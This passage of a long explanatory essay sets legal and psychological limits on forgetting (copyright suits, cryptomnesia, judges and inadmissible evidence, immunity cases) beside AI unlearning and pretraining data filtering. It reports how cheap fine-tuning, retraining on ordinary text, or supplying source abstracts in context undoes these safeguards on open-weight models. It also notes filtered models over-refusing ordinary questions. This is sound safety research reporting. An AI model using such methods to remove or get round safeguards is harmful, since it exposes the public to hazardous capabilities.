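At the trial in March 2025, Marchick said she had never shown *Bucky* to anyone at the animation studio, and the film's directors said they had never heard of it. According to the Daily Journal (2025), Disney's lawyer told the jurors that the film's development files contained over 2 million emails, none of which mentioned Woodall or *Bucky*. The jury took about two and a half hours to decide that Woodall had not proved access, so it never compared the stories.

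Emails can't rule out a conversation, but the film took about five years to make, and a script its makers were copying would probably have left some trace in the files. Woodall's evidence was also poor. He had forged Marchick's name on a confidentiality agreement that a teenage model had signed. The judge refused a new trial in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Disney Defeats Writer's Bid for a 'Moana' Copyright Trial Redo*, 2025). The following May she finalised nearly $2.1 million in penalties against Woodall and his lawyer (Daily Journal, *Attorney sanctioned $532K for prolonging lawsuit over Disney's 'Moana'*, 2026).

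In *Freeman v. Wolff*, Lynne Freeman claimed that her unpublished novel had reached Tracy Wolff, author of the bestselling *Crave* series, through the literary agent who represented them both. Freeman's novel was about a 16-year-old girl in Alaska who falls in love. The agent, Emily Sylvan Kim, began representing Freeman in December 2010, according to a magistrate judge's report for the federal trial court in Manhattan (Southern District of New York, 2024).

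Returning strangers' manuscripts unopened does not protect a publisher from ideas that reach it through literary agents. The publisher relies on agents for new work, and an agent may have read hundreds of unpublished novels and may suggest changes to a client's draft. Those suggestions could include something from another writer's manuscript, and the agent might not remember where it came from.

No court has found that Kim did any of this. The magistrate judge advised against deciding the copyright claim without a trial, and a later ruling in *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (Wolff's legal name) in the Southern District of New York treated access as genuinely disputed. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) of the same court then ended the case in March by comparing the books. She found them similar only in the ways that all young adult "romantasy" novels are.

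Hershberger reported in July that Freeman must pay the defendants' legal fees, probably about $3.4 million, and post a $150,000 bond (*Defendants Awarded Legal Fees in 'Crave' Copyright Suit*, 2026). According to Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026), the court found that Freeman and her lawyers had acted in "extreme bad faith".

The *Moana* verdict for Disney, reached without a comparison of the stories, is some evidence that nothing leaked, though strictly it means only that Woodall failed to prove his case. McMahon ruled for Wolff without a trial on access, so her ruling leaves open whether Wolff ever saw or heard about Freeman's novel. Both defendants also spent years in court, so a plausible claim of access can be expensive even when the defendant wins.

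### Counting the verdicts

In his 2010 article "Death of Copyright", the lawyer Steven Lowe identified about 50 copyright suits against studios and television networks over the previous two decades. The defendants had won virtually all of them, mostly at summary judgment, where a judge decides the case without a trial. Lowe blames the law for making it almost impossible for writers to win. The Copyright Society's page on him describes his firm as best known for championing creative professionals. A studio lawyer could use the same list to argue that most of the claims were baseless.

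Defendants have continued to win. Law360's *9th Circ. Affirms Verdict Clearing Shyamalan Of Infringement* reports that an appeals court upheld a jury verdict for Apple and the filmmaker M. Night Shyamalan in an infringement case over the series *Servant*.

Many suits also end without anyone deciding who was right. According to Managing IP's *US copyright litigation report reveals file sharing cases now outnumber all others*, only 25% of the 14,669 copyright cases that had ended since 2009, excluding file sharing cases, reached a decision on the merits. One of Lowe's clients settled a suit over a reality show from Ashton Kutcher's production company in January 2017, weeks before a judge was due to rule, and the parties did not release the terms. A studio might settle because it had copied something or because a trial would cost more.

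A defendant can win clearly even after taking an idea from the earlier work. In 2009 a federal court in Tennessee ruled for the country singer Phil Vassar, finding that the differences between his song and an earlier one overwhelmed the similarities in their choruses. A commentary published by GW Law concludes from the opinion that Vassar had probably heard the earlier song and taken its central idea, nostalgia for the good old times. Even if that is right, the case would be a win for the defence in a count like Lowe's.

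Lowe's count also can't show whether refusing manuscripts helps. That would require comparing companies that read strangers' work with companies that send it back unread, and nobody appears to have done so.

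## Can knowledge be set aside once it has been learned?

A studio that returns manuscripts unread does not have to rely on its writers to forget them. But many barriers are set up only after someone has seen the guarded material, so they work only if that person can put it out of mind. Researchers have tested this ability in students and sitting judges, and most of them did badly. Developers who try to remove knowledge from a trained AI model run into a similar problem.

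### Mistaking someone else's idea for one's own

People sometimes remember an idea but forget where they came across it, and mistake it for their own. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiments on it in 1989, and most later researchers have used their design, which Perfect and Stark describe in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (2012). People in a small group take turns answering a question, such as naming musical instruments, and try not to repeat each other. Later, each person tries to list only their own answers, and then to come up with new ones that nobody has given.

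Brown and Murphy's participants presented other people's answers as their own in 3% to 9% of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). They did this most often when trying to think of something new. The Marginalian (2014) reports that at least 70% of them made the mistake at least once. These figures are consistent, since someone who has sixteen ideas, each with a 9% chance of being borrowed, has a 78% chance of borrowing at least one. In Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a computer to find words in a puzzle, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants.

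The rate also rises when people have worked on the idea. Perfect and Stark had students in groups of four think up unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick. The students then wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others and did nothing with the rest. When they tried to list their own ideas a week later, they wrongly claimed about 2% of the other people's ideas they had done nothing with, 4% of those they had pictured and 11% of those they had improved. Improving an idea for an elderly person's use had the same effect as improving it for their own, so the idea did not need to feel personal.

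People who improve someone else's idea can later mistake it for their own, which is a risk for editors and literary agents because they do this work for a living. The usual explanation is that people don't reliably remember where an idea came from, so they guess from clues, such as whether they remember working something out. Improving an idea leaves much the same clues as inventing it. Gingerich and Sullivan (2013) reviewed two decades of research in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* and found this explanation the most plausible.

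Motivation alone doesn't prevent unconscious plagiarism. Elliman (2009), in *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*, describes an experiment in which Stark, Perfect and Newstead offered people money for avoiding plagiarism, but nobody earned it. When listing their own ideas, 75% included at least one that wasn't theirs, and 92% offered at least one old idea as new. Care helps somewhat. In another study Elliman describes, people plagiarised less when the researchers told them to think hard about where each idea had come from, and more when they had to hurry.

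These rates may not apply to highly original work. Tenpenny and colleagues (1998), in *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism*, asked people for real examples of some categories and made-up examples of others. Participants repeated real examples more often than chance would predict, but not made-up ones. Someone who repeats a neighbour's answer of "trumpet" already knew about trumpets and has only forgotten that the neighbour mentioned them. The laboratory figures don't measure how often songwriters make the odder mistake of reproducing a stranger's melody.

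### George Harrison's song

The best-known example of that mistake is a court case. "He's So Fine", by the Chiffons, topped the American charts for five weeks while George Harrison was in the Beatles, and he knew the song. In 1970 he released "My Sweet Lord", and the owner of the earlier song sued.

In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, Judge Owen (1976) found the two tunes virtually identical. Each repeats one short phrase four times and then another phrase three or four times, and the first recording of Harrison's song had the same small extra note in the same place. Neither phrase was new, but Harrison's own expert had never come across the two in that sequence anywhere else. Harrison testified that the song began with two chords he was playing backstage in Copenhagen and took shape in a recording session with the singer Billy Preston. He could not say where the crucial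 notes had come from.

Owen did not think Harrison had copied on purpose, but the copying was still infringement in law. He concluded that the combination of notes had pleased Harrison because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he did not consciously remember.

Owen could not observe Harrison's memory, so he inferred the copying from access and similarity. *ABKCO Music v. Harrisongs Music*, the later appeal opinion, gives the same grounds for liability. A coincidence would have left the same evidence, and Owen accepted that Preston might have contributed some of the notes. A commentary published by GW Law disputes Owen's statement that the harmonies are identical. It also objects to his reliance on a written score, since Harrison could not read music and had hired someone else to write it down. The case is good evidence that honest forgetting is no defence to a copyright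 claim, but weaker evidence about what happened in Harrison's mind.

### Judges who know what they must ignore

Harrison apparently did not realise he was remembering anything. Judges, by contrast, usually know what they are supposed to disregard, because they must see evidence before they can exclude it. American courts presume that judges do disregard the evidence they exclude.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested that presumption on 265 judges at five training conferences. The judges decided short written cases. For each case, some judges read a version containing information they were legally required to ignore, while others read the same case without it. The table compares their decisions. Where judges had to rule on whether to admit the information, the last column includes only those who ruled it inadmissible.

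| What the judges had to ignore | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| A $175,000 demand made in settlement talks | Average award of $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A $10 million demand made in settlement talks | Average award of $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A claimant's damaging admission to his own lawyer | 55.6% ruled for the claimant | 29.2% |
| The sexual history of a woman alleging assault | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% |
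| An injured man's old fraud convictions | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a defendant gave prosecutors who had promised not to use them | Sentence of 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | 23.9% thought the search justified | 27.7% |
| A confession taken after the suspect asked for a lawyer | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% |

A few huge awards inflate the averages in the settlement cases, but the median award also rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high demand and fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low one. The effect of the fraud convictions was small enough that chance might explain it.

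In the third case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. On a tape of a private conversation, he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for one. Of all the judges who heard the tape, including the twelve who admitted it as evidence, 27.8% ruled for the consultant. That is almost the same as the figure for the judges who excluded it, so the comparison is probably not skewed by anything unusual about those judges. Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would step aside from such a case, and one drew and ticked an extra box marked "recuse self".

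The last two rows are the exceptions. In the confession case, the police kept questioning a robbery suspect after he had asked twice for a lawyer, and he eventually confessed, giving details of the crime that they had not told him. All but one of the 54 judges excluded the confession, and they then convicted about as often as judges who had never heard of it. In the search case, a policeman thought he smelled burnt drugs in a parked car. Judges who knew that he then found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon in the boot were hardly more likely to approve the search than judges who did not know what was inside.

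Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may decide familiar questions about searches by rules of thumb, without considering the outcome. Both exceptions concern police conduct, where judges have firm constitutional rules and plenty of practice, but these experiments can't show whether that is the reason. The experiments could also have missed a modest influence. If the confession had raised convictions by 20 percentage points, the study would have had about a two in three chance of detecting it, and only a one in four chance if the rise had been 10 points.

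Judges deciding real cases would have more evidence and more at stake than judges filling in a questionnaire. But these judges knew which fact to ignore and why, often because they had just made the ruling themselves, and in most of the cases the fact still affected them.

Jurors also have trouble ignoring what they have heard. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a review of earlier experiments, which found that inadmissible evidence still had a small but robust effect on verdicts after the judge told jurors to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said the evidence was illegally obtained. The judges in the robbery case, however, ignored the confession even though they knew the police had broken the rules.

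### How courts treat people who have been exposed

Courts trust prosecutors, witnesses and lawyers less than they trust judges. American prosecutors can force a reluctant witness to testify by promising not to use the testimony, or any evidence it leads them to, against that witness. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that this promise adequately protects the right not to incriminate oneself. But if prosecutors later charge the witness, they must prove that all their evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony. Justice Marshall, dissenting, doubted that the rule would work, because information can travel far through a large investigation and even an honest prosecutor can't be sure that nobody used the testimony along the way.

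The rule faced a severe test in the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under a promise of this kind in July 1987, on national television. Before he testified, the independent prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, and his team sealed the evidence they had already collected. They then avoided the broadcasts and the news coverage. In 1989 a jury convicted North on three counts.

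Walsh had walled off his own staff, but many of his witnesses had watched North testify on television. In *United States v. North* (1990), an appeals court set the convictions aside and ordered the trial judge to go through the witnesses' evidence, line by line if necessary. It held that even a witness who had only refreshed his memory by listening to North had used the forbidden testimony. At the hearing in September 1991, Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser and an important witness, said that North's testimony had influenced his own, and Walsh dropped the case.

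*United States v. Allen* (2017) concerned a witness who had read two defendants' compelled testimony and denied that it influenced him. Britain's FCA had required the defendants, former Rabobank traders Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to answer questions about the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. It later gave the transcripts to their former colleague Paul Robson, who became a key witness for American prosecutors. The prosecutors had avoided the transcripts, but Robson's account changed after he read them. The appeals court held that his general denial could not prove the change had another cause. It reversed both convictions and dismissed the charges.

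The prosecutors lost because they could not show that Robson had taken nothing from the transcripts. Nobody had to identify an answer that he had taken. KPMG likewise lost to Prince Jefri without any evidence that its staff had disclosed anything.

A lawsuit may require lawyers to read the other side's secrets. In *FTC v. Exxon* (1980), which arose from Exxon's purchase of an electrical manufacturer, an appeals court wrote that people find it very hard to "compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned", however good their intentions. Judges have since relied on this passage in patent disputes. If a lawyer studies a rival's unreleased design for a lawsuit and then helps her client draft a patent application, she could word it to cover the rival's next product, perhaps without realising why that wording occurred to her.

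A judge may therefore issue a protective order that bars any lawyer who has seen the secrets from drafting patents in the same field, often until a year or two after the lawsuit ends. In a 2010 case involving Deutsche Bank, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, ruled that such a ban must be no wider than the risk requires. A lawyer who only handles routine filings may be exempt. The order keeps the lawyer away from work in which she might use the secrets, rather than trying to make her forget them. The same precaution would have prevented some trouble for Quest, whose trial lawyer sent messages to the clean team.

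### Unlearning and the relearning test

An AI developer might want a finished model to lose its knowledge of pathogens, or of a book whose author has complained. The surest method is to retrain the model without the material, but this repeats the most expensive stage of the work. *Unlearning* methods instead try to change the existing model so that it no longer shows the knowledge.

The developer typically collects two sets of text, one on the unwanted topic and one on everything else. Further training then disrupts how the model handles the first set while preserving how it handles the second. In RMU, the method researchers most often use for comparison, this training pushes the model's internal response to the unwanted topic towards a random pattern. Another method, circuit breaking, trains small additions to the model until its response to harmful text no longer resembles the original.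 Afterwards the model usually does badly on questions about the topic.

A bad score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus faced the same difficulty with human memory in the nineteenth century. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and measured how much faster he learned them the second time. Any time saved meant that he had retained some memory of the lists.

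The relearning test applies this idea to models. A tester briefly trains the unlearned model on text related to the topic and checks whether its old ability comes back. The tester must also rule out that the new text simply taught the answers. One way is to train on some facts and test on others. If a model seems to have lost the names of all capital cities, and brief training on African capitals brings back the Asian ones, those names must still have been stored in it. The other way is to compare the unlearned model with a model never trained on the topic and see which learns faster.

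Early unlearning methods did poorly on such tests. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained models on some of the supposedly lost facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on the others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) cited multiple papers in which at most several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights, had undone existing safeguards. The models its team trained on filtered text resisted up to 10,000 steps. The paper also quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

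### Looking ignorant and being ignorant

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) shows how misleading a bad score can be. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with up to about a billion weights on text without the most heavily medical documents, then applied RMU to some of them. They measured ignorance by how low a probability a model gave the correct answers to medical questions. In the largest models, removing the documents raised this measure by 1.27 compared with a model trained on everything. Adding RMU raised it by 4.69.

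The RMU model therefore appeared to have far less medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi then trained both models on medical research papers until they could predict such text as well as the model trained on all the data. The model without RMU needed about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and the one with RMU needed about 150,000, roughly the length of a long novel, so most of the apparent gap in knowledge was superficial. Because RMU was applied to a model trained without most of the medical text, the experiment doesn't show how quickly an ordinary model would recover after unlearning. An ordinary model might well recover faster, because it would have more hidden knowledge to recover.

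Glarou and Jaggi's own method suppresses the knowledge during training. After every fifty ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had removed, which made the model worse at predicting them. The model scored 4.09 on the measure of ignorance, so it would have appeared slightly less ignorant than the RMU model on a medical quiz. But it needed about 2.09 million tokens to catch up, fourteen times as many as the RMU model.

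So suppression is not always superficial, and in this experiment it added a great deal to the protection from filtering. Timing seems to matter, because RMU used the same amount of medical text but was applied after the model had been trained. The protection is still limited, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. The method also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well on the much larger models that people use.

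Another approach resembles a clean room. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes suppressing knowledge in one model and then training a second to imitate its answers. The second model learns only from those answers, so it mostly doesn't acquire the suppressed knowledge. In a variant that requires less computation, the second model starts as a partly scrambled copy of the first. On small artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version of this variant resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation.

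### What a person and a model have in common

In both people and models, trying to suppress knowledge after exposure has generally worked less well than preventing the exposure. The judges' forbidden knowledge affected their decisions without anyone trying to bring it out, whereas the relearning test measures what happens when someone deliberately retrains a model, which an ordinary user of a company's chatbot usually can't do. An unlearned model might therefore show no sign of the knowledge in daily use and still be unsafe to release with its weights public, because anyone could then retrain it.

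Models are also easier to test than people. A developer can run the relearning test on a copy of the model and then delete the copy. To test McFarlane the same way, Walsh would have had to show him North's testimony again, which would have increased McFarlane's exposure to it.

The larger difference is that a developer whose unlearned model fails the test can train a new one without the material, whereas Walsh could not undo McFarlane's exposure to the hearings. Retraining is very expensive, though, and it works only if the developer can find everything that needs to be left out.

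## Does removing hazardous text from training data keep a model ignorant?

A developer who wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start has to remove the relevant documents before training. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so the developer has to filter them with software, which misses some hazardous documents and removes some harmless ones.

### How a filter chooses

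The simplest filter is a list of technical terms that seldom appear outside the hazardous subject. A program flags any document that contains, say, two of them. This is fast but crude, because a history of vaccination may use the same terms as a paper on making a virus spread. Many developers therefore add a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, which scores each flagged document between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the hazardous examples. The developer picks a threshold, deletes every document that scores above it and trains the main model on the remaining data.

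Because hazardous documents are rare, a filter with a low error rate can still discard far more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 of 500 million documents are hazardous and that a word list catches 98% of them. It removes 49,000 and leaves 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it discards about 5 million of them, roughly a hundred for each hazardous document it removes.

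Now suppose a classifier checks everything the list has flagged. It confirms 98% of the correct flags and only 10% of the false ones. The number of harmless documents lost falls to about 500,000, but the classifier also clears 980 hazardous documents that the list had caught, so 1,980 now reach the model. A different threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the developer needs a better classifier to reduce both.

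In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues built a filter like this to remove biology that is relevant to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself, as a stand-in for truly dangerous material. They had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in those papers rather than in general biology. The filter flagged any document containing two or more of the resulting 6,178 terms. This caught 8.42% of about 410 million documents, or some 34.5 million.

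Most of the flagged documents were probably harmless. When the team had a classifier check them and removed only those scoring above 0.5, the share removed fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. The team used stricter settings for its main experiments. It filtered the training data for some models with the word list alone. For others it added the classifier but set the threshold at about 0.01, so even a low score was enough to remove a document.

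The word list caught 98% of the target documents in the team's tests, but that figure may be too high for the open web. Most of the targets were scientific papers, or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. The team added ordinary web pages only if the list had already flagged them, so it was bound to catch every one. The test therefore can't measure how many relevant web pages contain none of the listed terms. The Sixth Circuit noted the same problem with the work of filter teams.

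### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, but differed in how the team filtered their data. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

To measure what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a proxy for knowledge useful in making bioweapons. Blind guessing among the four options should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. They also ran a second version that showed the model each answer separately and measured how probable the model found it.

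| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers judged separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with a classifier for the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the second version, the filtered models scored at about chance, but on ordinary multiple choice they scored nine or ten points above it. Some of that margin may come from knowledge that got past the filter, and some from guessing from shortcuts in the questions, since the team could remove only those that all three of its other models had found. After training on nearly 100,000 documents of other multiple-choice questions, filtered and unfiltered models both improved by about two points. The gap between them remained, so lack of practice with the format does not fully explain it.

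General ability held up well. The rise to 57.9% in the last row comes mostly from one reading comprehension test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering helps. With the word list alone, the score on a broad exam of school and professional subjects fell slightly, from 44.9% to 43.2%.

These models were weak by current standards. The team stopped extending their training once the unfiltered one could score above 50% on the full set of biology questions. Recalling facts for an exam is also very different from planning and carrying out laboratory work, so the scores are a better measure of ignorance of a subject than of danger.

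### Removing words and keeping the document

A document filter has to keep or discard each text whole. If an article about growing vegetables mentions food poisoning once, discarding it also removes the gardening advice. But keeping it leaves the mention in the training data, and models can learn from small amounts of text. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents, a few of which contained short French phrases.

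Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their classifier judged each token by the words on both sides, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. In the stricter of two versions, they replaced every medical token with a blank marker and never trained the model to predict the marker.

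Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on questions from two sets of medical exams. One filtered model's output described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

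The filter worked even though the classifier got about 11% of tokens wrong, judged against the researchers' reference labels. It became much less effective when the researchers deliberately added a few more errors. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold and removing far more text, but this also made the models worse at other subjects, and recovering that performance took larger training runs.

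Removing a subject from a model's training data doesn't necessarily stop the model from recognising questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the rest normally. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

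The researchers suspect that the token-filtered model was telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough for a model to refuse a whole subject. It would be less useful to a developer who wanted the model to discuss one branch of medicine and refuse another, because the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

### The harmless knowledge that goes too

Medicine and biology overlap, and Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores on biology questions. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the same trade-off with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is closer to the real concern. They compared six ways of detecting such text.

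The researchers had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones and tested the classifiers on those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they tried having it check only what the small model had flagged.

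That should have improved the filter, but the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they had used to rank the classifiers. A classifier can therefore get an excellent test score but fail as a filter, and the developer may not find out without training a model on the filtered data.

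The small classifier did better alone. Filtering with it reduced the model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of only about three questions in a hundred. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. By the same measure, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42% of the advantage on multiple choice and all of it on the second version of the test. Anthropic's researchers found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or science at the threshold they chose. When they filtered more aggressively, performance in chemistry and biology fell most.

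A filtered model may do well on average on a science exam but lack the virology that a vaccine researcher needs. A developer could train a separate model for each kind of user, but training is expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same result from a single training run. They gave a model a large main network and a few small add-on modules, including one for virology and one for cybersecurity. When the model trained on virology papers, the virology module always learned from them, while the main network learned from them only half the time. The developer can then keep the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and switch it off for everyone else.

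With a module switched off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered data and resisted brief retraining about as well. The method also worked much better than filtering when the researchers had labelled only part of the hazardous text. That matters because *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on a related method, identifies the difficulty of getting good labels for so much text as the critical problem with filters. But the modules protect a publicly released model only if the developer first deletes the sensitive ones from the files.

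### Putting the knowledge back by retraining

To test how well their filtered models would resist an attacker who had the weights, O'Brien and colleagues trained them twice through a collection of 24,453 papers on the subject the filter targeted. The two passes totaled 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps, more than any earlier test of this kind that they found.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which tries to disrupt the knowledge after training. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better when the model judged each answer separately. Retraining on the removed subject undid circuit breaking far sooner than filtering. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject.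 A company that retrains a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

The team also had a language model rewrite the removed papers to include errors, then trained some of the filtered models on the rewritten versions. This gave no convincing extra protection and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the biological-sounding text helped the models guess.

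O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle in absolute terms. An attacker who can run a hundred steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in rented computing. They also take 10,000 steps to be enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still substantially resistant at that point.

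An attacker may find the text harder to get than the computing power. The collection of papers and questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to produce, and it was only a proxy for truly dangerous material. Assembling the real material would take expertise as well as money. But an attacker wouldn't need to write exam questions, and nobody knows how good the collection would have to be.

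Other experiments suggest that it takes much less training to undo the effect of filtering. In the DETER experiments, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model with filtering alone caught up with an unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, around a three-thousandth of what the *Deep Ignorance* models had gone through.

The two studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi's models had to match an unfiltered model at predicting the text of medical papers, which a model can get better at by picking up vocabulary and style. The *Deep Ignorance* models had to answer specific questions. The medical models were also much smaller, so even the unfiltered one had less knowledge to match, and the attackers used whichever settings restored performance fastest. A figure for how much retraining a filter withstands therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was tested.

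Within one study the comparisons are more useful. These are the numbers of tokens each of Glarou and Jaggi's models needed to catch up:

| Method | Smallest model (113 million weights) | Largest model (about 1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Filtering whole documents became no harder to undo as the models grew, while the benefit of suppression rose from threefold to twentyfold. Suppression's advantage over token filtering may be smaller than it looks, because when the researchers continued retraining well past the point of catching up, the suppressed and token-filtered models ended up about equally bad at medical questions.

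Suppression also makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. If an ordinary filter wrongly flags a harmless document, the model never sees it, but if the developer then uses that document for suppression, the model learns to do worse on it. The researchers' filter was already severe, removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all the text.

### Models that read proteins and DNA

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of language. Researchers use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein, among other things, and usually release the weights. The usual safeguard is to filter the training data. For example, Evo 2's developers trained their DNA model without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

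Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that briefly retraining Evo 2 on viruses excluded from its training data restored part of the ability it lacked. Training on some viruses quickly improved its predictions for their close relatives, but helped much less with distant ones. They also found relevant information in the model before any retraining, presumably learned from the sequences that remained in its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes another attempt to retrain Evo 2 on excluded viruses, which gave it a modest ability at one task.

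Nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so these studies can't show how much the filter originally achieved. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, addressed this by training matched protein models, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made most of them clearly worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged.

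Retraining on the removed proteins then restored nearly all the lost ability, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model. Most of the necessary data is already public, so an attacker would not have to pay to assemble it. Much of the original loss was in a single family of viruses, the one whose proteins the unfiltered models had predicted best, and performance on some other families barely changed. The tests measured predictions about proteins, and the researchers caution that they don't know how those predictions relate to the ability to do harm.

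### Do the results carry over to larger models?

Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering had more effect in larger models. Rathi and Radford found the same in language models of up to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues in models of up to 5 billion. This is encouraging for developers, whose most capable models are much larger.

The effect in each study is the gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model, and that gap can widen while both models improve, as it did with the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues compared the predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. For viral proteins, going from the smallest model to the largest added 0.196 to the unfiltered score and 0.071 to the filtered one. The largest filtered model was further behind its unfiltered counterpart, but it was still better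 at viral proteins than the smallest filtered model. A developer who worries about what a model can do, and not just how it compares with a more dangerous one, should look at the filtered model's own gain.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or work it out from a few examples supplied by a user. In the invented example above, a filter that caught 98% of hazardous documents still missed 1,000. A model with a few billion weights might learn little from them, but these experiments can't show what a far larger one would learn.

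### Giving the model the missing page

A user can also put the missing knowledge into a filtered model's context. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with an open-book exam. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered subject, then gave their models each question either alone or with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

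This matters because many AI systems can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can give a model a search tool could usually run the search themselves, in which case the model adds little. That is a fair point about facts that are easy to look up, but it is less convincing when the person can find a long technical paper and can't understand it. The open-book exam doesn't settle how much a filtered model would help then, because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract. The exam shows that a filtered model can find a stated fact, but not whether it could explain a difficult method or notice a mistake in one.

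Circuit breaking was more useful here because it made the models bad at answering even when the text they were given contained the answer. Presumably it disrupts how a model handles the subject as well as what it remembers. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but every defence, including the combination, failed when the researchers retrained a model and then gave it the abstracts.

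A company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of this weakness by training its model without the hazardous material, keeping that material in a separate database, and connecting the database only for vetted users. The model could then help a vaccine laboratory without having that knowledge when it talks to the public.

### Facts and habits

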